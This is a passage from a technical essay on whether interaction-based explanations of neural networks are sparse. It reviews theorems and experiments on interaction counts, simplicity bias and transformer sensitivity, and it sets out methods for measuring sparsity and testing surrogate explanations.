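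The conditions also don't restrict cancellation between positive and negative interactions. In any function of ten features, adding 1 to the coefficients of 22 pairs and subtracting 1 from those of 22 others leaves every average output unchanged, but can create 44 more interactions. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their limit becomes much higher when positive and negative effects almost cancel. By definition, A⁽ᵏ⁾ divided by η⁽ᵏ⁾ is the total absolute size of the interactions of order k, so the limit for a real network is that total divided by the threshold. Such a limit holds for any list of numbers, and computing it requires knowing all the interactions first.

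The theorem limits the number of interactions above the threshold, but not the combined effect of the rest. Ren and colleagues argue that most of the rest are exactly zero, because a network would need implausibly elaborate training to make so many outputs nearly, but not exactly, cancel. But a gently curved response produces near-cancellation without any special training. If the output is e^(0.1m) when m words remain, every interaction of order k equals 0.105ᵏ, or 0.105, 0.011 and 0.0012 for the first three orders.

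### The theorem's own figures

Ren and colleagues tested the conditions on 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, masking ten words in each and using their 5% threshold for salience.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages whose average output never fell | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Salient interactions in those passages | 29.1 | 50.7 | 30.2 |
| Salient interactions in the other passages | 42.7 | 79.7 | 65.9 |
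| Salient interactions up to order nine | 28.7 | 50.5 | 30.1 |
| The theorem's limit | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |

The counts are low compared with the 1,024 possible sets, and the limits are about six or seven times higher than the counts. The theorem does not apply to passages that break the second condition, monotonicity. Those passages had about 1.5 to 2.2 times as many salient interactions as the passages that meet it, but still fewer than 80 on average. Monotonicity is therefore associated with sparser interactions, but something else must keep the number low in passages without it.

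The fourth row leaves out the interaction of order ten, which the first condition assumes to be zero. Its averages are too low to have been taken over all the passages, so they probably cover only the monotone ones. If so, the difference between the second and fourth rows is the share of passages in which the order-ten interaction was salient, about 33% for OPT, 18% for LLaMA and 3% for Aquila. Even the weakest possible version of the first condition would then fail for a good number of passages.

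Averages also don't show how much the passages differ. For OPT, the average number of salient interactions was 29 ± 52. If 52 is the standard deviation, at least one passage had more than 120.

Ren and colleagues selected the passages and cleaned the outputs in ways that favour the theorem. They dropped passages in which the ten words together raised the log-odds by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. This removes cases in which the average output decreases from the fully masked passage to the complete one. Before counting interactions, they also used a fit that rewards sparsity to adjust each output by up to 4% of the difference between the outputs for those two passages. An interaction of order five adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so these adjustments could shift it by as much as 1.28 times that difference.

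The third condition does distinguish ordinary text from a parity task. For the language models, p was between about 0.9 and 1.5. Ren and colleagues also trained a small network to decide whether a ten-digit binary sequence contains an odd number of ones, and its p was between 9.9 and 19.7. They trained it on 1,000 random sequences when only 1,024 exist, so the network may have memorised many answers instead of learning the rule.

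These experiments all used ten words, so they don't show how the count grows with the length of the text. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restates the limit as proportional to n^ξ/τ and puts ξ between 1.9 and 2.2. If ξ is 2, going from ten words to 100 would multiply the limit by 100, to between 18,000 and 29,000 interactions. That is a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible interactions, but still far too many for an explanation.

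### Smoothness in place of a maximum order

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues dropped the maximum order and the polynomial limit. They kept the requirement that the average output rise with the number of features kept, and added a limit on how abruptly the rise can change:

$$\left|\bar v(k+2)-2\bar v(k+1)+\bar v(k)\right|\le\frac{C}{n}.$$

Here v̄(k) is the average output with k features kept, scaled so that it starts at 0 and stays below 1. With ten features and C = 1, the average gain from one more feature can differ from the previous gain by at most 0.1. This condition is easier to check than the absence of high-order interactions, because a sample of masks of each size is enough to estimate the averages. Zhang and colleagues report that both criteria hold for most inputs in their language, image and 3D-object models.

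The new limit on the number of salient interactions is B/(ηε), where B is the smallest total of absolute per-order sums, counting AND and OR terms, that reproduces the average outputs to within ε. For each setting, Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 random sequences of averages that meet the criteria and took the 95th percentile of B. This is not a worst case, because one sequence in twenty has a larger B. The percentile was at most 7.8 or 108.5, depending on the settings.

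Their experiments used an ε of about 0.02, and the mean η for language models was 0.376. With these values, B = 7.8 gives a limit of about 1,040, about half of the 2,048 AND and OR terms for ten words. Even B = 1, roughly the smallest possible value when the output on the complete input is 1, gives a limit of 133. The measured averages were between 10 and 79, so the limit is consistent with them but does not explain why they are so low.

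This version also measures cancellation, using η, which is calculated within each order. η was above 0.1 for 96.6% of language inputs and 86.9% of images, and its mean for images was 0.247. But the fitting procedure minimises the total absolute size of the interactions, which is the denominator of η, so a high η is partly a result of the procedure. The group's fine-tuning study, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, also found large sets of interactions whose positive and negative effects almost cancel. It measured cancellation across all orders together, so its figures are not directly comparable with η. Still, the figures show that a model can contain many interactions that together have little effect on its average outputs.

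### Five kinds of function without sparse interactions

Ren and colleagues list five cases in which a network's Möbius coefficients are not sparse. The last column gives example tasks where similar functions could arise.

| Case | Condition it breaks | Similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the output | Maximum order | Scores from a few sampled answers; networks retrained for every mask |
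| Output that depends only on how many features remain | Monotonicity, in their example | Checking whether a text contains exactly five names |
| OR of many features | Maximum order | Finding a fact that several sentences repeat |
| Periodic function | Maximum order and monotonicity | Clock times, compass directions, remainders after division |
| Parity of all features | Monotonicity, and p may be large | Checksums, repeated negation |

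The number of interactions that counting produces depends on how the output uses the count. If the output is the number of complaints in a review, each complaint adds 1 and there are no interactions. If the output is the square of that number, every pair of complaints interacts, but no larger set does. If the output is 1 when at least five of ten possible complaints are present and 0 otherwise, 638 Möbius coefficients are non-zero. In this last example the average output never falls as complaints are added, so monotonicity alone does not guarantee sparsity. The smoothness criterion would exclude this example unless C is at least 10.

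Interactions in a periodic function can also be small or large, depending on how far each feature turns the angle. Suppose the output is the sine of an angle, and each feature kept turns the angle by a radians. An interaction of order k then has a size of at most (2 sin(a/2))ᵏ. For a = 0.1 this is about 0.1ᵏ, so the function is close to additive. For a = 1 it is about 0.96ᵏ, so large interactions can occur at every order. Adding a few minutes to a clock time is therefore nearly additive, but adding enough hours to pass twelve many times is not.

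A checksum resembles parity. The last digit of a ten-digit ISBN, the number that identifies a book, is chosen so that a weighted sum of all ten digits is divisible by 11. Changing any one digit makes a valid number invalid, so a model that correctly checks the number must depend on all ten at once. Some search problems may have a similar structure. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points to a connection between parity and the path-star task, in which a model must find the correct arm of a star-shaped graph.

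Ren and colleagues consider parity unusual in classification, and suggest treating a large OR as one concept. This is reasonable for the blue sky in a photograph, but less reassuring for language models, which people also use to check numbers, trace code and combine repeated evidence.

### Simplicity as short description

A separate argument for sparsity is that networks tend to learn simple functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) says this tendency exists even before training, and cites a 2019 result by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues that most of a network's possible parameter settings produce low-complexity functions.

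But a function with a short description need not be sparse or low-order. The parity of 100 words takes one line to describe and has the highest possible order. A majority vote among 101 words is just as easy to describe, but no short list of Fourier coefficients reproduces it. Its 101 single-word coefficients are equal and together account for about 64% of the variance, while another 11% is spread evenly over 166,650 triples.

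The strength of the simplicity bias also depends on the network's design. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares how two types of network learn parities from noisy features. It also mentions networks whose special activation functions bias them towards complex functions rather than simple ones. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* examines how the role and usefulness of the bias differ between types of image task.

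### Sensitivity and transformers

Sensitivity, the number of single-feature changes that would alter the output, is a measure of simplicity directly related to interaction order. Changing any one feature always changes parity, but it changes a majority vote only when the count is close to a tie. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must lie in a very steep minimum of the training loss, where small changes in its parameters greatly increase the error. In their experiments, the minimum for parity became steeper as the inputs got longer, while the minimum for majority hardly changed. A transformer may therefore be able to represent parity but still be unlikely to learn it.

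Low sensitivity implies low order. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) gives the standard result for yes-or-no functions. If flipping each feature with probability ν changes the output with probability q, then at most a fraction 3q of the squared Fourier weight lies above order 1/ν. For example, if flipping each feature with probability 0.1 changes the output 5% of the time, at least 85% of the weight is on sets of up to ten features.

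But with 100 features, there are about 19 trillion such sets. A theorem by Ehud Friedgut shows that a yes-or-no function with low average sensitivity is close to one that depends on a limited number of features, regardless of the total. But the number it depends on can grow exponentially with the sensitivity, and the theorem does not cover real-valued outputs such as log-odds.

A function can have low sensitivity and still be dense in the Möbius basis. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* notes that inputs to low-sensitivity functions contain redundant information. For example, if ten words each supply the same cue, the function is an OR of those ten words, which is dense in this basis even though removing any one of the words doesn't change the output.

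Work from 2026 strengthens the evidence for low sensitivity, but this is not evidence for sparsity. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has some inputs at which changing any one symbol leaves the output unchanged. In its experiments, this bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training. The result predicts that FIRST, which returns the first symbol of a string, is practically unlearnable, because changing that symbol changes the output on every input. Yet FIRST is a single Fourier term of order one, so the bias can work against one of the sparsest functions possible.

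*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) questions average sensitivity as a measure for language models. It is hard to extend to real-valued outputs, and averaging over positions hides that the first and last tokens consistently have the most influence. The paper instead proposes measuring how stable the output is under random noise. If a few positions matter much more than the rest, that is some support for sparsity, but the interactions among them would still have to be counted.

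A trained model may also have lower-order interactions than the true function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers that learn from noisy features. If each feature in a balanced dataset is wrong with probability 0.1, the best prediction multiplies every Fourier coefficient of order k in the true function by 0.8ᵏ. A single-feature effect keeps 80% of its size, a five-way interaction 33% and a ten-way interaction 11%. The best predictor from noisy data therefore usually has lower sensitivity than the true function. A learner biased towards low sensitivity will learn this predictor, even when the data would in principle allow it to find the true function. Transformers did recover several commonly studied functions despite the noise, but *Trapped by simplicity* argues that these are exceptions.

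These results describe how a network's output varies across different inputs, usually bit strings, whereas an explanation describes how it varies as different parts of one input are masked. The results apply to explanations only if the model responds to a mask token much as it responds to an ordinary replacement word.

### Staircase learning

Networks can learn a high-order interaction more easily if they have already learned parts of it. Let three features take the values −1 and +1 with equal probability, and let the outcome be

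$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3.$$

In a staircase, x₁ is the only feature that correlates with the outcome by itself, so the network learns it first. Using x₁ makes it easier to find that x₂ changes the effect of x₁, and then that x₃ changes the effect of the pair. If the outcome is x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single feature or pair correlates with it, so the network has no early signal about which features matter. With 100 features, it would have to find one triple out of 161,700, or one set of five out of about 75 million for an interaction of order five.

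*Sometimes less is more* summarises work from 2021 and 2022 by Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues, who showed that a staircase structure is necessary and nearly sufficient for ordinary gradient training to learn a sparse function with a two-layer network. The result assumes that the function is sparse, so it can't explain sparsity. It does support hierarchy and agrees with the high staircase rates that Butler and colleagues measured in DistilBERT and CLIP, although the Fourier basis produces some of that pattern by itself.

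Later results confirm the obstacle and show that training can sometimes overcome it. According to the same summary, Shoshani and Shamir proved in 2025 that networks with one hidden layer fail to learn fixed parities, with guarantees of failure that strengthen exponentially as the order grows. Kou and colleagues showed in 2024 that a two-layer network can learn a parity of a few features if training uses only the sign of each gradient. Daniely and Malach had shown in 2020 that networks can learn parities when the features are not evenly balanced. If each of the three features above is +1 in 75% of the data, the pure three-way product has a correlation of about 0.22 with each of them, which gives training a signal to start from. Most words are absent from most texts, so real data may often provide such a signal.

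### How interactions change during training

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* tracks the interactions in image, text and 3D-object networks from initialisation. Before training, most of the interaction strength was at medium orders. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions shrank almost to zero and low-order ones grew. In the second phase, the networks gradually acquired interactions of higher and higher order. This phase began at about the time the gap between training and test loss started to widen.

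The starting pattern can be explained without learned rules. If the outputs for all masks of ten features were independent random numbers, total strength would be greatest at order six, because the number of sets varies with order and the Möbius basis amplifies noise more at higher orders.

To explain the later changes, Ren and colleagues treat training as a regression with noise. In their model, the noise on an interaction of order k has variance 2ᵏσ², and σ² gradually falls during training. If a network had only one interaction to learn, the best estimate under this noise would be the interaction's final value divided by 1 + 4ᵏσ².

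| Order of the interaction | Share learned at σ² = 0.01 | Share learned at σ² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 61% | 99% |
| 5 | 9% | 91% |

The model reproduces the measured distributions well, but Ren and colleagues choose σ² at each stage to fit them best and take the final interactions from the trained network. The model therefore explains why the network learns low-order interactions first, but does not predict how many interactions it will end up with.

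Two studies from 2026 found a similar sequence. Zhang and colleagues trained VGG-16, an image classifier, on small photographs. After eight of 256 passes through the data, single features and pairs accounted for most of the interaction strength. Medium- and high-order interactions grew later, as the network overfitted. The fine-tuned language models likewise lost mostly high-order interactions before gaining new ones. These findings support the idea that interactions are mostly low-order early in training, but they are evidence against sparsity lasting in trained networks.

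## How to measure sparsity without assuming it

An analyst has to measure whether a particular model's response is sparse, because theory does not settle the question. A short list of interactions from SPEX or ProxySPEX is poor evidence of sparsity, since both methods return short lists for dense functions too. The measurements below require only the model's outputs on chosen masks. They use Fourier coefficients and masks that keep each feature with probability one half.

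The same invented function serves for all of them. A text has 100 words, and f is the model's output minus its mean over all masks. The variance of f is 1, and its Fourier coefficients are:

| Terms | Number | Size of each coefficient | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 10 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Pairs of those ten words, each word in one pair | 5 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Triples with random signs, spread evenly over all 100 words | 4,000 | 0.01 | 40% |

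Fifteen terms explain 60% of the variance, but it takes 3,015 to explain 90%.

### The noise floor

A hosted model may return slightly different scores for the same text, and a score based on a few sampled answers certainly will. To measure this, one runs the model twice on each of a few hundred random masks. If y and y′ are the two outputs, the noise variance is

$$\sigma^2=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-y')^2\big].$$

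Running each of 200 masks twice takes 400 calls and estimates the noise variance σ² to within about 10%. If the features are training images, each repeat requires training another network on the same images with a new random seed.

If σ² is 0.02 in the example, no surrogate can explain more than 1/1.02, or about 98%, of the variance in the measured outputs. Independent noise spreads evenly over all 2ⁿ coefficients, so it looks like a dense function with an average order of n/2.

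Repeats cannot detect irregularities that are the same every time. These irregularities are part of the value function, so they count as interactions in all the later measurements.

### Average order

Flipping one feature in a mask reverses the sign of every Fourier term that contains it and leaves the others alone. Half the change in the output is therefore the sum of the terms containing that feature, and its average square is the sum of their squared coefficients. Adding this up over all features counts a pair twice and a triple three times:

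$$\bar k=\frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{f(S)-f(S^{(i)})}{2}\right)^2\right]=\frac{\sum_T|T|\,F(T)^2}{\sum_{T\ne\emptyset}F(T)^2},$$

where S⁽ⁱ⁾ is the mask S with feature i flipped. The result is the same variance-weighted average order as in the film-review and HotpotQA figures (1 for an additive function), but it requires no fitted terms. For "never fails", the sum over the two words is 2.125 + 1.625 = 3.75, and dividing by the variance of 2.1875 gives 1.71.

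In the 100-word example, the average order is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.0. Estimating it to within about 7% takes 2,000 calls, with a thousand random masks each evaluated before and after flipping one random word. Noise adds nσ²/2 to the sum. In the example this addition is 1.0, so noise of only 2% raises the apparent average order to 2.9. Correcting for this requires subtracting nσ²/2 from the sum and σ² from the variance before dividing.

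Statisticians call the average order the mean dimension. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) compares three ways of sampling it. With N comparisons for each of d features, using a separate pair of inputs for each comparison takes 2Nd model calls. Comparing each of N baseline inputs with d altered versions takes N(d + 1). Changing one feature after another in a continuous chain takes Nd + 1. The two designs that reuse outputs are about twice as efficient for additive functions. For some functions with occasional extreme values, separate pairs are more accurate despite needing more model calls, because an extreme output at a baseline input affects all d comparisons made with it.

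Hoyt and Owen applied this to a network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Its ten output scores, before conversion to probabilities, had average orders between 1.35 and 2.0. With an average of 2.0, interactions among 100 or more pixels can account for at most 1/99, or about 1%, of the variance. The method requires the pixels to vary independently, so these figures describe scrambled images more than digits. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (2022) treats dependent features as a separate case. Using randomly drawn masks avoids the problem of dependent pixels.

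A low average order, like low order in general, does not indicate how many terms there are. Each feature's contribution to the average order, called its influence, is a little more informative. In the example, the ten strong words have an influence of 0.092 each and the other 90 have 0.012 each. The 90 weak words hold 54% of the total, which suggests that much of the output depends on terms outside the strong words. Measuring every word's influence with 100 baseline masks takes 10,100 calls.

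*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* reports a related measurement on GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, using derivatives of the output instead of masks. In texts of 256 tokens, five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. No function can have more than ten such tokens, since the shares add up to one, although the paper compares the count with a limit of 1,024 from Friedgut's theorem. The result is still useful because these few tokens together held at least half of the total influence.

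### Noise stability

The average order can't distinguish a function made of pairs from an equal mixture of single words and triples. Noise stability can, because it measures how similar the outputs remain when many features change at once. One draws a mask S, makes a copy S′, and redraws each feature's on-off choice in the copy with probability 1 − ρ. A Fourier term contributes to the average product of the two outputs only if none of its features is redrawn, which has probability ρ to the power of its order. The noise stability, as defined in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, is therefore

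$$\mathbb{E}[f(S)f(S')]=\sum_T\rho^{|T|}F(T)^2.$$

The table compares the example with two other functions of variance 1.

| ρ | Additive function | Only pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The last two functions have the same average order and are nearly indistinguishable at ρ = 0.9, but they are easier to tell apart at lower ρ. With 10,000 pairs of masks, or 20,000 calls, the standard error is about 0.01, which is small enough to distinguish 0.30 from 0.25. Independent noise in the two outputs cancels on average, so only the variance needs correcting.

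In principle, measuring the stability at several values of ρ gives the share of variance at each order, but small measurement errors can produce large errors in those shares. For example, if the analyst knows that no term has order above three and measures the stability at ρ = 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 with a standard error of 0.01, the estimated share of the triples has a standard error of 0.27, compared with a true share of 0.4. The curve is therefore better suited to ruling out a proposed distribution of variance across orders than to estimating the full distribution.

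Subtracting the mean first can change the result. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* uses stability under Gaussian noise to bound the share of a model's output at order 15 and above. The bounds are very small, for example 0.0005 for GPT-2 and 0.02 for RoBERTa, compared with 0.003 and 0.19 from average sensitivity. But the paper divides by the average squared output, which includes the squared mean. For a function with zero mean, a bound of this kind can't fall below 1/15, or about 0.067. The GPT-2 bound therefore implies that variation in the output made up less than 1% of the average squared output, and it doesn't show how much of that variation is high-order.

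### The effective number of coefficients

Neither of the last two measures counts terms. A count that requires no list of the coefficients is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_T F(T)^2\big)^2}{\sum_T F(T)^4}.$$

If s coefficients have equal size and the rest are zero, this equals s. The numerator is the squared variance. The denominator comes from products of four outputs:

$$\sum_T F(T)^4=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,f(y)\,f(z)\,f(x+y+z)\big].$$

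Here x, y and z are independent random masks, and x + y + z is their bitwise sum, which keeps a feature if an odd number of the three masks keep it. Each output is a sum of Fourier terms. When the four outputs are multiplied, a product of four terms averages to zero unless all four are the same term, because its sign is otherwise random. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* cover the Blum-Luby-Rubinfeld test, which uses a similar idea with three outputs to check whether a yes-or-no function is a single parity.

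In the example, 15 coefficients each have a fourth power of 0.0016, and the 4,000 triples each have a fourth power of 0.00000001. These add up to 0.02404, so the effective number is 42. The triples hold 40% of the variance but raise the effective number by only 27, from 15, because taking fourth powers gives the large coefficients nearly all the weight. The 42 largest terms explain just 60% of the variance. If a single coefficient held half the variance and a million equal ones shared the rest, the effective number would be 4. A low value therefore doesn't show that a function is sparse, though a high value is good evidence that it is dense.

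The measurement is also noisy. When the variance of f is 1, a single product has a standard deviation of about 1, while the average we want to detect is 1/N_eff. The standard error after m products is 1/√m, so reducing it to the size of that average takes N_eff² products, or about 1,730 in the example. Reducing it to a quarter of the average takes about 27,700 products, or about 111,000 calls if every product uses four new outputs.

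Reusing outputs greatly reduces the number of model calls this takes. SPEX builds 256 masks from its 8-bit codes, and one can flip the same random group of features in all of them. The bitwise sum of any three of the resulting masks is also in the set, so 256 outputs give 690,880 different products of four distinct outputs. These products are not independent, mainly because two large coefficients may share a bin. In the example, one set leaves a standard error of roughly half the signal, and 20 sets with fresh codes (5,120 calls) reduce it to about 11% of the signal.

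### The variance outside the heaviest bins

The dense remainder is easier to see when coefficients are grouped into bins and each bin's sum of squares is measured. *Fast Fourier Sparsity Testing* (Yaroslavtsev and Zhou, 2019) uses this approach to estimate how far a function is from the nearest function with s terms, without identifying any of the terms. It assigns the coefficients to bins at random and estimates the sum of squares in each bin. The total for the s bins with the largest sums then approximates the variance that the best s terms could explain.

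An analyst can adapt this to SPEX's masks by repeating the 256 runs with the same codes and a new random group of flipped features each time. If U(j) is the sum of the coefficients in bin j, with the signs that the flips give them, the average of U(j)² over the repeats is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(j)^2\big]=\sum_{T:\ \mathrm{code}(T)=j}F(T)^2.$$

Twenty repeats take 5,120 calls. In the example, the 15 heaviest bins hold about 0.62 of the variance, with 0.60 from the large coefficients and 0.02 from triples that fall in the same bins. This leaves an estimate of 0.38 for the remainder, whose true value is 0.40. Two large coefficients in one bin would stop SPEX's decoder, but they have little effect on this estimate because their squares add up. Noise adds σ²/256 to every bin, which one can subtract.

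The method works only if there are far more bins than terms. In the example with 256 bins, the 150 heaviest would hold at least 83% of the variance, while the best list of 150 terms explains 61%. The number of calls does not depend on the length of the text.

### Every mask of a few features

For 10 to 12 features, one can compute all 1,024 to 4,096 outputs and obtain the exact spectrum. The natural plot shows how the share of variance explained rises as one adds coefficients from largest to smallest. Ren and colleagues instead plot each interaction's strength as a fraction of the strongest interaction's. In such a plot, the example's 4,000 triples would appear as a flat line at 5% of the maximum, which is easy to mistake for zero.

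Suppose an analyst enumerates every subset of twelve words, the ten strong ones and two others, while keeping the remaining 88 in the text. About 68% of the triples contain none of the twelve words and become part of the constant. Another 28% contain exactly one of them and merge into that word's coefficient. On average, 17 terms explain about 98% of the remaining variance. The complete spectrum of the twelve words therefore looks very sparse, even though 40% of the full function's variance is in a dense remainder.

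The analyst can detect this by repeating the enumeration with other random choices for the 88 background words. The triples then contribute with different signs, and the single-word coefficients vary by about 0.1 around their true values of 0.2 or zero. The variance within an enumeration averages 0.73, compared with 1 for the full function. The other 0.27 is variance between backgrounds, which a single enumeration cannot show. Repeating the enumeration for ten backgrounds takes 40,960 calls.

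The 98% also needs a baseline. If the 4,096 outputs were independent random numbers, the 17 largest coefficients would explain about 4% of the variance, but almost any smooth function would exceed that. A stricter baseline keeps the total variance measured at each order and draws the individual coefficients at random. The 17 largest would then explain about 85%. Most of the difference between 4% and 85% comes from variance being concentrated in low-order terms, so the evidence for sparsity beyond that is the difference between 85% and 98%.

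A third control is the same network before training, run on the same text and masks. Randomly initialised transformers tend to have low sensitivity, so their spectra may look fairly simple too. If 17 terms explain 95% for the untrained network, training accounts for little of the sparsity. An untrained network's outputs may vary only slightly between masks, so the noise floor needs checking again.

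The next table shows how well the measurements distinguish the example from a function with the same 15 large terms and no triples, rescaled to a variance of 1.

| Measurement | 15 terms only | With the 4,000 triples | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average order | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2,000 |
| Noise stability at ρ = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 20,000 |
| Effective number of coefficients | 15 | 42 | 5,120 |
| Variance outside the 15 heaviest bins | 0 | 0.38 | 5,120 |
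| Share explained by 17 terms, twelve words enumerated | 100% | 98% | 4,096 |

Enumeration with one background is the only exact method in the table, and it separates the two functions least.

### What property testing proves

Computer scientists have asked how few of a function's outputs are enough to decide whether it is sparse. Their algorithms, called property testers, must usually accept a sparse function and usually reject one that is far from every sparse function. They may give either answer for functions in between.

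*Testing Fourier Dimensionality and Sparsity* (Gopalan, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2011) proved that for yes-or-no functions, the number of outputs needed to test sparsity depends on the number of terms s and the permitted error, but not on the number of features. Its tester puts the coefficients into at least 100s² random bins, so that s nonzero coefficients are unlikely to share a bin. It then estimates the sum of squared coefficients in each bin and rejects the function if more than s of these sums are clearly above zero. The tester needs roughly s¹⁴ outputs, and the paper showed that any tester needs at least on the order of √s. *Implicit Sensing for Fourier Sparse Boolean Functions* (Ghosh, Maitra and Roy) reduces the number of outputs sufficient for testing to about s⁴ and raises the minimum to the order of s.

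These theorems rely on a property of yes-or-no functions. If such a function, with outputs −1 and 1, has at most s terms, every coefficient is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ, where k is the logarithm of s to base 2, rounded up. With 15 terms, every non-zero coefficient is at least 1/16 in size, so the function can't have a tail of tiny coefficients. A model's logit has no such restriction. Converting the logit to a yes-or-no answer by taking its sign wouldn't solve this, because Gopalan and colleagues note that taking the sign of a sparse function can destroy its sparsity.

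The tester also allows almost no dense remainder. It is guaranteed to reject a function once the squares of the coefficients too small to count individually add up to 1/(20s²)², which is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for s = 15 terms. With the published settings, estimating a single bin at that s would take on the order of 10²⁷ outputs, so the result shows that sparsity is testable in principle, but nobody could run this test on a language model.

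Yaroslavtsev and Zhou study real-valued functions, where almost every coefficient may be non-zero, and point out that a test for exact sparsity is then trivial because it can always reject. Estimating to within ε how far a function is from the nearest one with s terms takes on the order of s/ε⁴ outputs. For 15 terms and an error of 0.1, that is 150,000 outputs before constant factors, several times what SPEX uses for a text of 100 words. The adaptation with 256 bins needs fewer outputs but has no such guarantee.

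The problem is harder if the analyst can't choose the masks. *Testing noisy low-degree polynomials for sparsity* (Bao, De and colleagues, 2025) studies functions of limited order observed with noise on random inputs. Even at order two, distinguishing functions with one term from those far from any function with three terms takes a number of samples that grows with the logarithm of the number of features. The paper's algorithm avoids this growth by distinguishing functions with s terms from those far from any function with a much larger number of terms. For a fixed error, that larger number is proportional to s² at order two and s³ at order three.

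One step in their argument gives a check that needs only a single model call. If a function has variance 1 and only s non-zero Fourier coefficients, no output can lie more than √s from the mean. So if an output is r standard deviations from the mean, the function has at least r² non-zero coefficients. In the earlier example, one word adds 1 to the output and twenty others add 10 only when all are present. Over random masks, the mean and the standard deviation are both about 0.5. The unmasked text gives 11, which is 21 standard deviations above the mean, so the function must have at least 441 non-zero coefficients. If the unmasked output is close to the mean, the function could have few non-zero coefficients or many.

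## How to tell whether a sparse explanation is misleading

Suppose an analyst explains a model's response to a 100-word text with ten terms, five for single words and five for pairs of other words. The total variance over half-masked texts is 1, and each term has a Fourier coefficient of size about 0.26. Together the terms explain 70% of the variance, so R² is 0.70. The other 30% comes from 100,000 of the 161,700 possible three-word interactions, each with a coefficient of size √(0.3/100,000), or about 0.0017.

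Leaving out any one triple would be harmless, but together the triples shift the output by about 0.55 on a typical half-masked text. Their absolute values add up to 173, so the shift reaches 173 on any mask where all their terms have the same sign, while the ten named terms never add more than 2.6. The signs may all agree on the full text, for example if the model's score rises steeply once most of the text is in place. The shift on the fully masked text would then be −173, because each triple's term changes sign when all three of its words are masked. If the signs on the full text are randomly mixed instead, the error there is only about 0.55.

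The checks below test for this failure and for several related ones.

### Fresh masks at several retention rates

R² must be computed on masks that the method did not use for fitting. A regression with 200 terms, fitted to random numbers on 1,300 masks, would explain about 15% of their variance on those same masks. Butler and colleagues test on 1,000 new masks per input, which is usually enough, because the standard error of an R² near 0.70 is then roughly 0.016.

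The analyst should then test the surrogate, without refitting it, on masks that keep 80% and 95% of the words, and on the full text. The table shows what would happen in the example. The first column is for a function that contains only the ten named terms.

| Test masks | Ten terms only | With triples, mixed signs | With triples, aligned signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², keeping 50% of words | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
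| R², keeping 80% | 1.00 | about 0.63 | about −6 |
| R², keeping 95% | 1.00 | about 0.1 | about −45 |
| Error on the full text | 0 | about 0.55 | 173 |

Testing on half-masked texts does not distinguish the last two columns. When the signs are mixed, R² also drops at 95%, but mainly because the output varies less among nearly complete texts. The typical error stays at 0.55. The analyst should therefore report the error in output units alongside R².

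The half-masked texts do contain one warning sign, and finding it takes no extra model calls. Among 10,000 of these texts, about two keep 68 words or more. With aligned signs, the surrogate's error on those two would average more than 6, over ten times the typical error. Plotting the errors against the number of words kept would show this.

Results from Kang and colleagues show that the choice of masks can matter greatly for a real model. They used two methods to fit formulas that included all sets of features up to a given size. Faith-Banzhaf weights all masks equally, while Faith-Shap gives most weight to masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing. If a response contained only single effects and pairs, both methods would recover the same formula, apart from sampling error. On film reviews of 8 to 15 words, the pairwise formulas nearly agreed, with an R² over uniformly random masks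 of 0.96 for Faith-Banzhaf and 0.93 for Faith-Shap. On HotpotQA texts of 8 to 15 sentences, the figures were 0.63 and −19.14. Sampling error may explain some of that gap, but the results show that a pairwise formula that fits one kind of mask well may fit another poorly.

Some methods pass the full-text test automatically. KernelSHAP, the standard regression method for Shapley values, and OddSHAP both force their surrogates to match the model on the full input and the fully masked input. For these methods, texts with one or two words removed are a better test.

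An explanation with a high R² can also miss the part of a model that matters most. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted simple surrogates to regression networks and found that some matched the network's predictions closely but did not reproduce its accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogate predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. These surrogates describe predictions across records rather than masks of one input, but in either case the 5% of variance an explanation misses may contain whatever makes the network better than a linear model.

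### R² as the number of masks grows

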